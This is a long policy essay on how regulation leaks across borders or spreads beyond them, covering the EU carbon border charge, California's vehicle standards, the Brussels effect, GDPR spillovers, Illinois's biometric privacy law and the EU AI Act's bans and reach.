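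Importers can deduct a carbon price the producer has already paid in another country. Haas (2026) reported in November, in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, that the EU would count payments under Turkey's trading scheme. If a Turkish steelmaker had paid €20 per ton of carbon dioxide at home, the importer in the example would owe €30 per ton of carbon dioxide, or €60 per ton of steel. This gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because otherwise the EU collects the money.

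The EU is also trying to close gaps in what the charge covers. If it applies to steel but not to steel products, a manufacturer can move abroad, buy steel there without paying for carbon and ship the finished product to Europe. The European Commission has proposed adding 180 such steel and aluminum products (Silva, 2026, *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension*). From January 2027, the charge will also apply to goods entering Norway and Iceland (Silva, 2026, *EU to extend CBAM to Norway and Iceland from 2027*). On December 1, 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal to strengthen the system (Council of the EU, 2026, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*).

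Even a complete charge on imports would leave some leakage. It wouldn't help a European steelmaker that loses customers outside Europe, or stop cheaper fuel from raising emissions elsewhere. Foreign producers could also copy California's electricity importers. A company with one clean steel mill and one dirty one could send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest at home. The EU would collect less money, and the company's emissions would stay the same. Charging every importer the same average rate would prevent this, but it would also overcharge the cleanest producers and remove their reward for cutting emissions.

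## Car and chemical standards: why some strict rules spread

The American lead limit applied to the air around recycling plants in the United States, so companies could avoid it by recycling the same batteries in Mexico. California's exhaust limits apply to new cars sold in the state, so a carmaker can't avoid them by building the cars in Mexico. If California instead limited paint fumes from car factories, a company could move its paint shop to Nevada and keep selling the same cars in California.

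A production rule limits how companies make something, while a product rule limits what they may sell. A company can escape a production rule by moving its factory, but to escape a product rule it has to give up its customers in that jurisdiction. With its carbon border charge, the EU is trying to make a production rule work more like a product rule.

Product rules can also spread. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described what became known as the California effect, in which other places adopt a large market's stricter standard and firms build to it. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) explains that companies must meet California's standards to sell there, and that making one design is often cheaper than making two.

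### California's car standards

Federal law generally stops states from setting their own emission standards for new cars. The exception is California, which can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under the Clean Air Act for a waiver to set stricter standards than the federal ones. The state had started fighting air pollution about a decade before the federal government did, according to the court opinion in *California v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. The opinion also quotes a comment, made while Congress was considering the waiver provision, that "the United States as a whole will benefit" from California's more advanced standards.

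Section 177 of the Clean Air Act lets other states copy California's standard but not write their own, so a carmaker faces at most two sets of rules. At least ten states have copied California recently. Each joined it in a 2025 lawsuit and had adopted at least one of the three sets of rules at issue, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Other states may have copied the rules without suing.

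As more states copy California's strict rule, carmakers have more reason to build a single design. Suppose cleaner equipment costs $100 a car, and designing, testing and stocking a second version costs $50 million a year. A company that sells 1 million cars a year in states without the rule would pay $100 million to equip them all, so it builds two versions. If states with 600,000 of those sales then adopt the rule, only 400,000 cars remain outside it. Equipping those costs $40 million, so it becomes cheaper to build only the clean version. Drivers in the remaining states then get cleaner cars even though their states haven't adopted the rule.

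This works for a standard that every car must meet, but not for a quota. California's Advanced Clean Cars II rule required electric cars to make up 35% of new car sales in 2026, rising to 100% in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). Suppose a company sells 1,000 cars in California and 1,000 in Texas, and 200 in each state are electric. It could reach 350 in California by building 150 more electric cars, or by shipping 150 electric cars from Texas and sending 150 gasoline cars to Texas, if it could find buyers for them. If it swapped the cars, its total electric sales would stay at 400, and the leakage rate would be 100%. So even a product rule can leak if companies can meet it by changing where they sell their products, much as electricity importers did with California's carbon price.

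### The federal action against the waivers

California's influence depends on a power that Congress gave it and can take back. In June 2025, President Trump signed three resolutions that revoked the waivers for California's Advanced Clean Cars II rule, its requirement for more zero-emission trucks, and its limit on nitrogen oxides. Congress had passed the resolutions under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel recent agency rules. The resolutions treat the waivers "as if they had never taken effect", according to the National Law Review, although manufacturers had been preparing to meet the standards from model year 2026. The revocation also threatened the rules of states that had copied California's, because those rules depended on the same waivers.

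The choice of law mattered because a resolution under this act needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes. But the act covers only regulations, and California argues that a waiver isn't a regulation. California and the ten other states sued on the day Trump signed. The government moved to dismiss the case that September, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. At a hearing on the motion, Judge Haywood Gilliam suggested that California's argument was legally untested but that there had been "some irregularity" in how Congress acted (California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*).

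The administration then targeted older waivers. In June 2026, the EPA sent Congress four more, including one from 2009, covering cars and small engines such as those in lawn equipment (Insurance Journal, *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress*, 2026). On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell blocked the effort with a preliminary injunction. The EPA said it was considering an appeal (Inside Climate News, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*). If the administration wins, California could not regulate tailpipe emissions for the indefinite future (Shepardson, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*, 2026).

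California's market didn't shrink during any of this. A state with a big market can influence companies elsewhere only while higher law allows it to regulate. If Congress overrode a state's AI law, the law would lose that influence too, however big the state's market.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended Vogel's idea to the EU and called the result the Brussels effect. In Bradford's theory, companies will apply a jurisdiction's rules worldwide only if the jurisdiction meets five conditions.

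For a strict rule to spread, the jurisdiction that sets it needs a large market. When Bradford wrote, the EU had about 500 million consumers and an economy of roughly $17 trillion, so few big exporters could do without it. But a company's response depends on how much of its own business is there. An EU rule on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had an insignificant effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean companies that sold many there adjusted.

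The jurisdiction also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out companies that break them. The EU has much more of this capacity for trade and competition than for corporate taxes, which its member states still control.

For a jurisdiction's standards to spread, they must be the strictest. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the weaker ones too, so an average rule gives it no reason to change. Until the 1980s, American consumer and environmental rules were often stricter than European ones, and European firms adjusted to them.

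For a strict rule to spread, it must apply to something that can't easily move away. European shoppers will mostly stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of toys or food. Money moves more easily, and Bradford thought an EU tax on financial transactions could send trading to financial centers elsewhere. This distinction is close to the one between product rules and production rules, but the two aren't identical because some factories are also hard to move.

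The last condition is that companies find it hard or expensive to keep different versions for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) gave legal, technical and economic reasons for it. Legally, two companies can't merge in America and remain separate in Europe. It may be technically difficult to separate European users' data from everyone else's. Even where two versions are possible, making only one may be cheaper, as in the car example. Some companies also want a single global brand, or don't want customers elsewhere to feel they are getting less protection than Europeans.

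Bradford says the theory depends most on this last condition. It is also the hardest to check in advance. Outsiders rarely know what a second version would cost, so they tend to infer that a product is non-divisible from the fact that a company sells only one version. If the condition is inferred from what companies already do, it will fit any outcome and can't be used to predict one.

### Chemicals, and the difference between firms and governments

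Bradford's main example of non-divisibility is REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which took effect in 2007. Companies that make or import at least a ton of a chemical in the EU each year must register it and supply safety data before they can sell it there. The EU can also restrict chemicals it considers too dangerous.

Suppose the EU restricts an ingredient in a paint that an American company sells in both Europe and the United States. The company could change the recipe everywhere, make a separate paint for Europe, or stop selling the paint there. Only changing the recipe everywhere would protect American painters. The company is most likely to do this if Europe buys much of the paint, the new ingredient costs little more, and cleaning the production line between two recipes is expensive. A rule that only requires registration need not change the paint, because the company can file its data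 and go on selling the same product.

REACH seems to have had only limited influence in the United States in its first five years. Some American companies adjusted, but most apparently had too little business reason to follow it at home. So a rule from a huge market with capable regulators can still fail to change what companies sell elsewhere.

Bradford describes two kinds of Brussels effect. In the "de facto" kind, companies follow the EU's rule worldwide while other countries' laws stay the same. In the "de jure" kind, other governments copy the rule. The first can lead to the second, because a company that has already paid to meet the strict standard has a reason to lobby for it at home, where it would also bind local rivals that don't export. Governments may also copy EU law because it is detailed, available in many languages and cheaper than writing their own.

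How long a change lasts depends partly on whether companies follow an EU rule by choice or because their own country has copied it. A company that follows the rule by choice can stop doing so outside the EU when its costs change. A copied law binds every company in the country, including those that never sold anything in Europe. But the government may have passed a similar law anyway, so similar laws are weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

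### European privacy law and websites elsewhere

Websites provide a much better measurement. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) studied what happened when the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, began to apply on May 25, 2018. When someone opens a web page, the browser usually also contacts other companies, for example to load ads or count visitors. These companies can collect personal data, and some store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognize the device later.

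The researchers tracked 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, using an archive that recorded the outside domains each homepage contacted about twice a month. They sorted the websites by the owner's location and by whether they showed signs of a European audience, such as a national web address, an EU language other than English, or a place in an EU country's traffic rankings. The GDPR applies if either the owner or the audience is in the EU. About 62% of the websites had neither an EU owner nor signs of a European audience.

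The table gives the change in contacts immediately after the law began to apply.

| Website owner and audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU owner, EU audience | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU owner, other audience | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Other owner, EU audience | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Other owner, other audience | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

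The 2.2% drop is statistically clear but small. These websites contacted about 15 outside domains each, so it amounts to roughly one fewer contact for every three websites. But there were many such websites. Multiplying each percentage by the number of websites and their average contacts gives a fall of about 40,000 contacts where the law applied and 23,000 where it didn't. On that rough count, the immediate leakage rate was about −57%, meaning that for every 100 contacts that disappeared where the law applied, another 57 disappeared elsewhere.

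Most of that extra benefit was temporary. By mid-November, websites with no link to the EU were contacting far more outside domains than just before the law. Their use of cookies had also returned to its earlier level by October, while the drop lasted on websites the law covered. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups around the time Safari and Firefox began blocking tracking cookies, so the GDPR probably didn't cause that decline.

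Because the GDPR might have affected every group of websites, Peukert and colleagues compared each group with itself just before and just after May 25, allowing for its existing trend. Another event at the same time could therefore distort the result. The obvious candidate is the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook data, which broke that March, but contacts with Facebook fell much more after the GDPR than after the scandal. Companies that had disclosed collecting personal data also lost about 6% of their contacts, as one would expect if privacy law was the cause.

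It is less clear that this was a Brussels effect as Bradford describes it, in which a global company adopts one standard because two would cost more. The changes came mostly from less popular websites, and a site with no European audience has no European version to match. Some owners may have made changes because they were unsure whether the law covered them, since its reach was unsettled in 2018. Others may have used advertising or analytics services that changed for all customers at once.

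### How a rule can cut activity elsewhere without anyone copying it

Economists have found other ways for leakage to be negative, at least in theory. *Negative Leakage* (Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, 2014) describes one that works through competition for workers and investment. Suppose a government taxes carbon from power plants, and power companies replace coal with wind turbines and solar panels, which take workers and investment to build. If these come from untaxed industries, those industries shrink and emit less.

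The tax also raises the price of electricity, so buyers switch to other goods, whose makers then emit more. In a simple version of the model with two industries, set out by Elliott and Fullerton (2013), in *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?*, the net effect is:

change in untaxed emissions = *k* × (*b* − *f*) × *c* × *t*

Here *k* is the taxed industry's share of the economy's labor and capital, *c* is carbon's share of its costs, and *t* is the percentage rise in its carbon price. The elasticities *b* and *f* measure how readily buyers switch to the untaxed good and how readily the taxed firms replace carbon with labor and capital, respectively. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% change in relative prices shifts the mix by 2%. Leakage is negative whenever *f* is larger than *b*.

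Suppose *k* is 0.4, *c* is 0.1, *t* is 10% and *f* is 1. If buyers switch easily and *b* is 2, untaxed emissions rise by 0.4%. If switching is hard and *b* is 0.5, untaxed emissions fall by 0.2%. The taxed industry's emissions fall by about 10% in both cases. If the two industries started with equal emissions, the leakage rate would be about 4% in the first case and −2% in the second.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the total supply of labor and capital is fixed and that both can move freely between the industries. The simple version also assumes no leakage through cheaper fuel.

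Winchester and Rausch (2013), in *A Numerical Investigation of the Potential for Negative Emissions Leakage*, tested what happens without that last assumption by simulating a carbon tax of $30 a ton in the western United States. When labor and capital could move between regions, leakage was positive in every case they tried. It was negative only when labor and capital could not move and fuel producers would cut output sharply after a tiny fall in price. The mechanism that Baylis and colleagues proposed can't explain those negative cases, because it requires labor and capital to move. In large models, fuel producers usually respond far less to price.

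Elliott and Fullerton were more successful with a tax on electricity alone, which has few substitutes. In a simulation where every country taxed it, leakage to other industries ranged from highly positive to slightly negative. Because this leakage was between industries rather than countries, the result is weak evidence about a rule that stops at a border. In the model in *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, by Baylis, Fullerton and Karney, every case of negative leakage makes people worse off before counting the benefits to the climate.

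Cheaper clean technology seems a more promising route. If a carbon price leads companies to invent machines that use less energy, other countries can use them too. In simulations, Gerlagh and Kuik (2014), in *Spill or leak?*, found that leakage could become negative even if this technology spread only moderately. They did not measure how much it spreads in practice, and patents or high prices could slow the spread. Software, such as the privacy tools that OpenAI built for Italy, is easier to share than machinery.

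## Illinois's biometric privacy law: effects outside the state

Facebook and Clearview AI both curtailed face recognition well beyond Illinois after residents and advocacy groups sued them under a 2008 state law. They did so even though fewer than 4% of Americans live in Illinois, and Bradford's first condition for a rule to spread is a large market. Other companies have responded to the law by switching off features in Illinois and selling them everywhere else.

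### Consent, fixed damages and the right to sue

Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA), passed in 2008, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and it may not sell the data at all.

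People can sue a company that violates their rights under the Illinois law. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher, plus lawyers' fees. Texas and Washington also have biometric privacy laws, but neither lets consumers sue, according to NBC Chicago.

The law does not apply to state and local government agencies, or to contractors while they work for those agencies. A Chicago detective can run a face search that a Chicago shop can't. In *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation*, Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) found that only 1% of 909 federal BIPA cases involved iris scans, probably because most users of iris scanners are government agencies.

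Few people sued under the law in its first decade. Stacy Rosenbach sued the theme park company Six Flags for taking her teenage son's fingerprint for a season pass, and in January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that she did not have to show any injury beyond the violation itself. In *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, Harger (2023) counted 9 suits under the law in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020.

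A second ruling greatly increased the possible damages. In 2023, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the court held that a new claim arises "with every scan or transmission", according to SHRM's *Illinois Governor Signs BIPA Amendment into Law*. An employee who clocks in and out with a fingerprint 250 days a year for four years would make 2,000 scans, which at $1,000 each would come to $2 million. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion.

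Lawmakers amended BIPA in 2024 so that a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person in the same way commits only one violation. The employee in the example could now recover $1,000. The amendment also lets people consent with an electronic signature, according to WilmerHale's *Illinois Legislature Modifies Damages Rule Under BIPA* (2024). New BIPA cases fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to a law firm's review quoted in TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*.

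### Facebook's settlement and the end of photo tagging

Facebook used to suggest names for the people in a photo by comparing their faces with stored templates of its users. In 2015, Illinois users filed class actions alleging that the company had never told them it was using facial recognition to create those templates. Facebook settled for $650 million, and in 2022 NBC Chicago reported that class members were receiving $397 each.

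Facebook had replaced the tagging tool in 2019 with a broader face recognition setting that was off by default. In November 2021 it shut down the whole system worldwide. More than a third of its daily users had opted in, and the company said it would delete over a billion face templates.

It is hard to tell how much of this Illinois caused. Facebook's parent company, Meta, explained the decision in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, a post by its head of AI (Pesenti, 2021). He cited "growing societal concerns" and a lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention Illinois or the settlement. A company has little reason to credit the people who sued it, so this omission isn't strong evidence that the lawsuit didn't matter. But there were other plausible reasons for the decision. Forrester's *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* suggested that consumers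 distrusted Facebook so much that the system's drawbacks had come to outweigh its benefits.

Meta could also have closed the system only in Illinois. In May 2022, six months after the announcement, it turned off some augmented reality filters in Illinois and Texas and left them on elsewhere. Snopes' *Did Texas Ban Instagram Filters?* rated the claim that Texas had banned the filters "Mostly False" because Meta had withdrawn them itself. Meta maintained that neither state's law covered the filters.

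Photo tagging is harder to limit to certain states than a filter is. To find users who had opted in, the software had to examine every face in a photo, and a photo uploaded in Indiana might show someone from Chicago who had never opted in. This makes it more plausible that Illinois's law led Meta to shut the system down well beyond the state, though it still doesn't explain why Meta also gave it up in Europe and Asia. The law was probably one of several causes.

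The closure also removed a feature for blind users everywhere, not just in Illinois. Facebook's software describes photos aloud for them, and it had been naming people in about 4% of the photos.

### What Meta has brought back

Pesenti had said Meta would keep working on narrower uses, such as helping people get back into locked accounts. The company began testing two such uses in October 2024, according to its *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024). One compares the faces in suspicious ads with celebrities' profile pictures. The other compares a user's video selfie with the pictures on the account they are trying to recover. Meta says it deletes the face data after each comparison.

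Meta left Illinois, Texas, the UK, the EU and South Korea out of the planned expansion of its trial of facial recognition to combat celeb-bait ads because it lacked clearance there, according to Biometric Update's *Meta reboots Facebook face biometrics to combat celeb bait ads*. Three months earlier, Meta had agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its collection of biometric data, Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024) reported.

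In March 2025, after talks with regulators, Meta announced it was bringing face recognition to the UK, the EU and South Korea. In Illinois, by contrast, BIPA gives no agency the power to approve a product in advance, so a company has to get consent from each person and hope that a court later finds it sufficient.

Meta has also worked on something much closer to the system it closed. In June 2026, WIRED found code for NameTag, a feature designed to identify people seen through Meta's smart glasses, in an app that millions of people had downloaded. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). The company removed the code a day after WIRED's report but denied that the timing was related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code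 from its smart glasses app*).

That September, families in Illinois and California sued Meta over NameTag (A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*). Kimery's *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (2026) reports allegations that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos to build the system. Meta did retreat in 2021, but the retreat may be temporary. No law outside Illinois required it, so Meta could largely reverse it by choice.

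### Clearview's agreement with the ACLU

Clearview's change is more durable because a court order requires it. In May 2020, the ACLU and groups representing people such as domestic violence survivors and undocumented immigrants sued the company in Chicago for taking Illinois residents' faceprints without consent. Clearview argued that BIPA could not regulate conduct outside Illinois, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. In August 2021, the judge refused to dismiss the case, and the two sides settled in May 2022.

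The terms, which ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* lists, treat buyers differently depending on who and where they are:

| Buyer | Access to Clearview's face database |
|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals, nationwide | Permanently barred, with narrow exceptions |
| Private companies in Illinois | Barred for five years, without those exceptions |
| State and local agencies in Illinois, including police | Barred for five years |
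| Police elsewhere and federal agencies | Still allowed |

Clearview also agreed to stop giving individual officers free trials without their employers' knowledge. Illinois residents can have their faces blocked from its search results, even when a police officer in another state is searching, but they must upload a photo to Clearview to do so.

The ACLU called the agreement a big win, and Clearview's lawyer called it a "huge win" for the company. The lawyer told Biometric Update (*Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*) that Clearview would make "no changes to its current business model". Clearview had already committed in 2021 to serving only law enforcement, but it did so after the ACLU sued, so the lawsuit may have caused the change before the settlement made it permanent. The agreement covers only the database. CyberScoop reported that private companies could still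 buy Clearview's facial recognition technology.

The settlement let Clearview keep its main customers. TribLive noted that the company could still serve ICE and police outside Illinois. That is why officers in Leander could later run searches for Austin. An Illinois detective who lost access could have asked police in another state for the same favor. Such requests would be leakage, but there is no count of them.

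The agreement's five-year limits run out around May 2027. Illinois police could then become customers again, because BIPA exempts contractors working for government agencies. Only the ban on private access will remain, and it applies to businesses in every state.

### Features that stop at the state line

Amazon's Ring started offering face recognition for its doorbells and cameras in December 2025. The feature, Familiar Faces, is off by default and notifies an owner that "Chris" is at the door rather than "a person". Ring's support page *Familiar Faces* says it is unavailable in Illinois, Texas, Quebec and Portland, Oregon, "due to specific legislation". Portland is included although the best-known part of its law covers businesses open to the public, such as stores, rather than homes.

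Other camera makers have drawn different lines:

| Feature | Withheld in | Limited in |
|---|---|---|
| Ring Familiar Faces | Illinois, Texas, Portland and Quebec | No places listed |
| Google Nest familiar face detection | Illinois | No places listed |
| Wyze Friendly Faces | Illinois | California, Colorado, Connecticut, New York City, Oregon, Quebec, Texas, Utah, Virginia and Washington State |

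The Nest entry comes from Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* and the last row from a Wyze help page. All three companies withhold the feature in Illinois, but only Ring also withholds it in Texas. The obvious difference between the two states is that individuals can sue in Illinois, while only the attorney general can in Texas. A case by the attorney general can still be very expensive, as it was for Meta.

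Withholding a product or feature from Illinois does not by itself move its use elsewhere, but it also protects nobody outside the state. A Chicago resident who visits a friend in Indiana can still have their face scanned at the door.

Ring's own rules may not give people in Indiana much protection either. Ring tells owners that some laws require them to get visitors' explicit consent and that they should check before turning the feature on. According to Android Authority, a company spokesperson told The Washington Post that users were responsible for following such laws. An owner who ignores this advice may break a law that Ring itself has avoided breaking.

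### When a company withdraws a feature everywhere

A carmaker may need a second design to sell a dirtier car outside California, but a software company can switch off a feature in one state quite cheaply. It should therefore usually prefer doing that to changing its product everywhere, except when it can't tell whose faces it is scanning or where those people live.

Suppose a face recognition feature has 100 million American users, 4 million of them in Illinois, and will earn $2 from each. The company would earn $8 million from the Illinois users, but if it scans them without consent, it could owe each of them $1,000, or $4 billion in total. It can avoid this liability by withholding the feature in Illinois and still earn $192 million elsewhere.

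Now suppose the company mistakenly leaves the feature on for 5% of its Illinois users. Those 200,000 people could win $1,000 each, or $200 million in total. That is more than the feature earns, so the company would do better to drop it in every state. If they settled for $397 each, as Facebook's users did, the cost would be only about $79 million, and the company would still do better to exclude only Illinois. The expected payout therefore matters as much as the accuracy of the company's location data.

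Google has made mistakes in locating even doorbells, which are an easy case because they stay at one address. A Nest owner called Tsiz (2023) complained on the company's support forum that the software had blocked face detection as if the cameras were in Illinois, which they were not. Google's representative suggested checking the home address entered during setup. Another user, BrandonOwen, wrote in *Familiar Face Detection* that he had entered a Missouri address but found that his internet connection ran through a server in Chicago.

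Google loses a little goodwill from these errors but pays no damages. It could owe damages if someone in Illinois turned the feature on by entering an Indiana address. That would be like an Italian using a VPN to reach ChatGPT, except that the camera would also scan neighbors who had no part in the deception.

Clearview's position was much worse. Refusing Illinois customers would not remove Illinois residents' faces from its database, and the company often could not know where the people in its photos lived. The settlement requires it to keep trying to filter out photos taken in or uploaded from Illinois, but that would miss a photo of a Chicago family taken and uploaded in Florida.

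A third choice is to get consent, if a feature scans only the person using it. Someone who records a video selfie to recover an account can sign a release on the same screen. A delivery driver walking up to a doorbell can't practically sign one, and Ring's software may keep an unnamed visitor's face data for 30 days. If a camera scanned 50 visitors without consent, the possible damages would be at least $50,000, far more than any doorbell subscription brings in.

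Companies may also withdraw features that the law allows. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022), a study of BIPA court proceedings, found that most cases settle before judges have clarified how the law applies to the technology. Given this uncertainty, a company may drop a feature it believes is lawful rather than risk paying $1,000 per user if it is wrong. Meta, for example, withdrew filters that it considered lawful.

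### What researchers have counted

Most of the research on BIPA counts lawsuits. Harger, an economist at the Chamber of Progress, searched a legal database and found 296 federal and 381 state cases. About 88% were disputes between workers and employers over biometric time clocks. Among the 121 separate consumer cases Harger studied more closely, 78% involved face scans, often to verify identity or try on products virtually.

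Bloomberg Law's *Most Illinois Biometric Privacy Suits Hit Employers, Study Finds* (2023) pointed out that the Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group, and the group's study warns other states against copying Illinois. The study's count of time clock cases is still useful because it suggests that the law may have affected business mainly through time clocks in factories and restaurants, rather than through the consumer products that attract most of the attention.

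Fensom and colleagues found a different mix in federal court, where 52% of the cases involved fingerprints and 40% involved faces. The two studies are compatible because Harger found that most time clock cases stayed in state court.

Neither study measures what happened to products. Researchers could measure this by recording which face recognition features companies offer in each state and comparing Illinois with similar states before and after 2019, when lawsuits became much easier to win. They could also check whether Illinois employers went back to cards and passwords. Harger wrote in 2023 that earlier quantitative work on the law's economic effects was limited. There is still no good estimate of how many products Illinois has lost or how many companies changed their practices nationally.

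### Lost services and lawyers' fees

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers BIPA "privacy legislation gone too far". In *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), it argues that huge settlements have led companies to limit the technology they offer in Illinois or leave the state. The claim about limited technology is plainly true, since Ring, Google and Wyze all list features that people in Illinois can't use. It is less clear how many companies have left.

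Critics also say that the law mostly enriches lawyers. Harger found that in eight consumer settlements, plaintiffs' law firms received an average of $11.5 million per firm per case, while individuals received an average of $506. This comparison overstates the imbalance, because a few firms share the fees while a very large number of people share the rest. For example, if lawyers had taken a quarter of Facebook's $650 million, the remainder would have covered about 1.2 million payments of $397. Still, a worker who lost only a few seconds at a time clock may not need $1,000, and the prospect of fees encourages lawyers to look for technical violations.

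The law's defenders reply that people should control their own biometric data. Legislators passed the law unanimously, according to the ACLU of Illinois, which led the campaign for it (*Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*). The law allows face recognition with consent, so a company that leaves Illinois has either chosen not to ask for consent or built a product for which asking is impractical. EFF argues that asking is impractical for Ring's face recognition feature, which scans everyone who approaches, including postal workers and children selling cookies, who get no benefit from the owner's alerts.

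This reply is convincing for doorbells, where the lost convenience is small and most of the people scanned are not customers. It is weaker for Meta's scam detection. Meta says that in testing, face recognition more than doubled the number of fake celebrity ads it could catch, and that it immediately deletes the face data from each ad. If fear of lawsuits keeps such a tool out of Illinois, residents may lose money to scams while gaining very little privacy.

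The 2024 amendment was partly meant to keep the consent rule while reducing its cost to businesses. It seems to have reduced lawsuits, but it has not clearly brought products back. Ring still left Illinois out when it launched Familiar Faces more than a year after the change, apparently because it could owe one payment of $1,000 to each stranger at the door.

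## The EU AI Act: rules that reach abroad and bans that stop at the border

A company can avoid Illinois's biometric privacy law by keeping a feature out of the state. The drafters of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also worried about a kind of avoidance that is harder to spot, in which a European company has someone abroad run the AI and send back the results. The Act therefore covers some systems that nobody sells or operates in Europe. Its bans do much less to restrict exports, and a European company may generally sell customers abroad a system that nobody may use in the EU.

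The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest alone. The bans have applied since February 2, 2025.

### Three of the bans

The table summarizes three of them, following the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines don't bind the courts.

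| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Face scraping | Supplying or using AI that builds a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage | Collecting images of specific people |
| Emotion recognition | Supplying or using AI that infers emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and uses elsewhere, such as on shoppers |
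| Live face recognition | Use by police in publicly accessible places | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects in listed crimes, and preventing imminent threats such as terrorist attacks |

The guidelines illustrate the scraping ban with an unnamed company whose methods closely resemble Clearview's. They also address an obvious workaround by treating a company that collects faces one group at a time, until it has nearly everyone's, as scraping without a target. But the ban covers the tool that gathers the faces, not searches of the finished database, which fall under separate rules. If a company built its database before February 2025 and has stopped adding to it through untargeted scraping, only data protection law limits the database itself.

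Police who want to use an exception for live recognition normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Their country must also have passed a law allowing it, and they must notify regulators of each use.

The police ban has gaps. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, even when an intelligence agency hires a private company to run them. Ireland and Denmark may also opt out under older treaty terms. Their exceptions probably won't cause much leakage, because a live search finds only people who walk past the cameras, so police in Berlin would gain little from asking Dublin for help. An intelligence agency with cameras in Berlin would be far more useful to Berlin police, though the Act applies once anyone uses the system for ordinary policing.

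### Work sent abroad

A foreign company must follow the Act if it supplies an AI system in the EU, including through a website or cloud service. It must also do so if people in the EU use the system's output. Recital 22, an explanatory passage at the front of the law, gives preventing "circumvention" as a reason for the second rule.

Suppose a retailer in Lyon sends videos of job interviews to a contractor in Manila, whose software scores each applicant, and the contractor emails the scores back. Nobody has sold the software in Europe, and it runs on servers in the Philippines, so a rule limited to sales and use inside the EU would not cover it. The AI Act covers both the contractor and the software's maker because the retailer uses the scores in Lyon.

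Their duties depend on what the software measures. Software that rates the content of applicants' answers is high-risk, because the Act lists recruitment among the sensitive uses, but the duties for high-risk software don't start until December 2027. Software that infers enthusiasm or nervousness from applicants' faces is probably banned already. The ban covers the "workplace" because workers are in a weak position to object, and that reason applies at least as strongly to people who need a job.

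The retailer is the easiest of the three to punish. Under the guidelines, an organization is a system's deployer, the Act's term for a professional user, even if a contractor operates the system on its behalf and under its control. A French regulator could therefore act against the retailer without pursuing anyone in Manila. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

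The rule is weaker if the software's output reaches Europe only through a person. The contractor's staff might read the scores, write their own recommendations and send only those to Lyon. Lawyers could then dispute whether the retailer had used the system's output. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", and the contractor could claim it intended the scores only for its own staff. A regulator would also have to find out that software was involved, and an email recommending an applicant need not mention it.

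The Act explicitly exempts authorities outside the EU that use AI under a law enforcement cooperation agreement, provided their country adequately protects fundamental rights. A detective in Milan could receive a match from an American agency that the Act does not bind. Under the recital, the Italian police would remain accountable for using the match lawfully. This accountability makes the exemption stricter than Pittsburgh's exemption for tools run by other governments, but it depends on someone recording where the match came from.

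### What European firms may still export

The Act's definitions leave room for companies to export banned systems. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system on the EU market, and "putting into service" means supplying it for first use in the EU. A company in Paris that sells emotion recognition only to employers in Dubai does neither. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so the company can build the product in Paris too.

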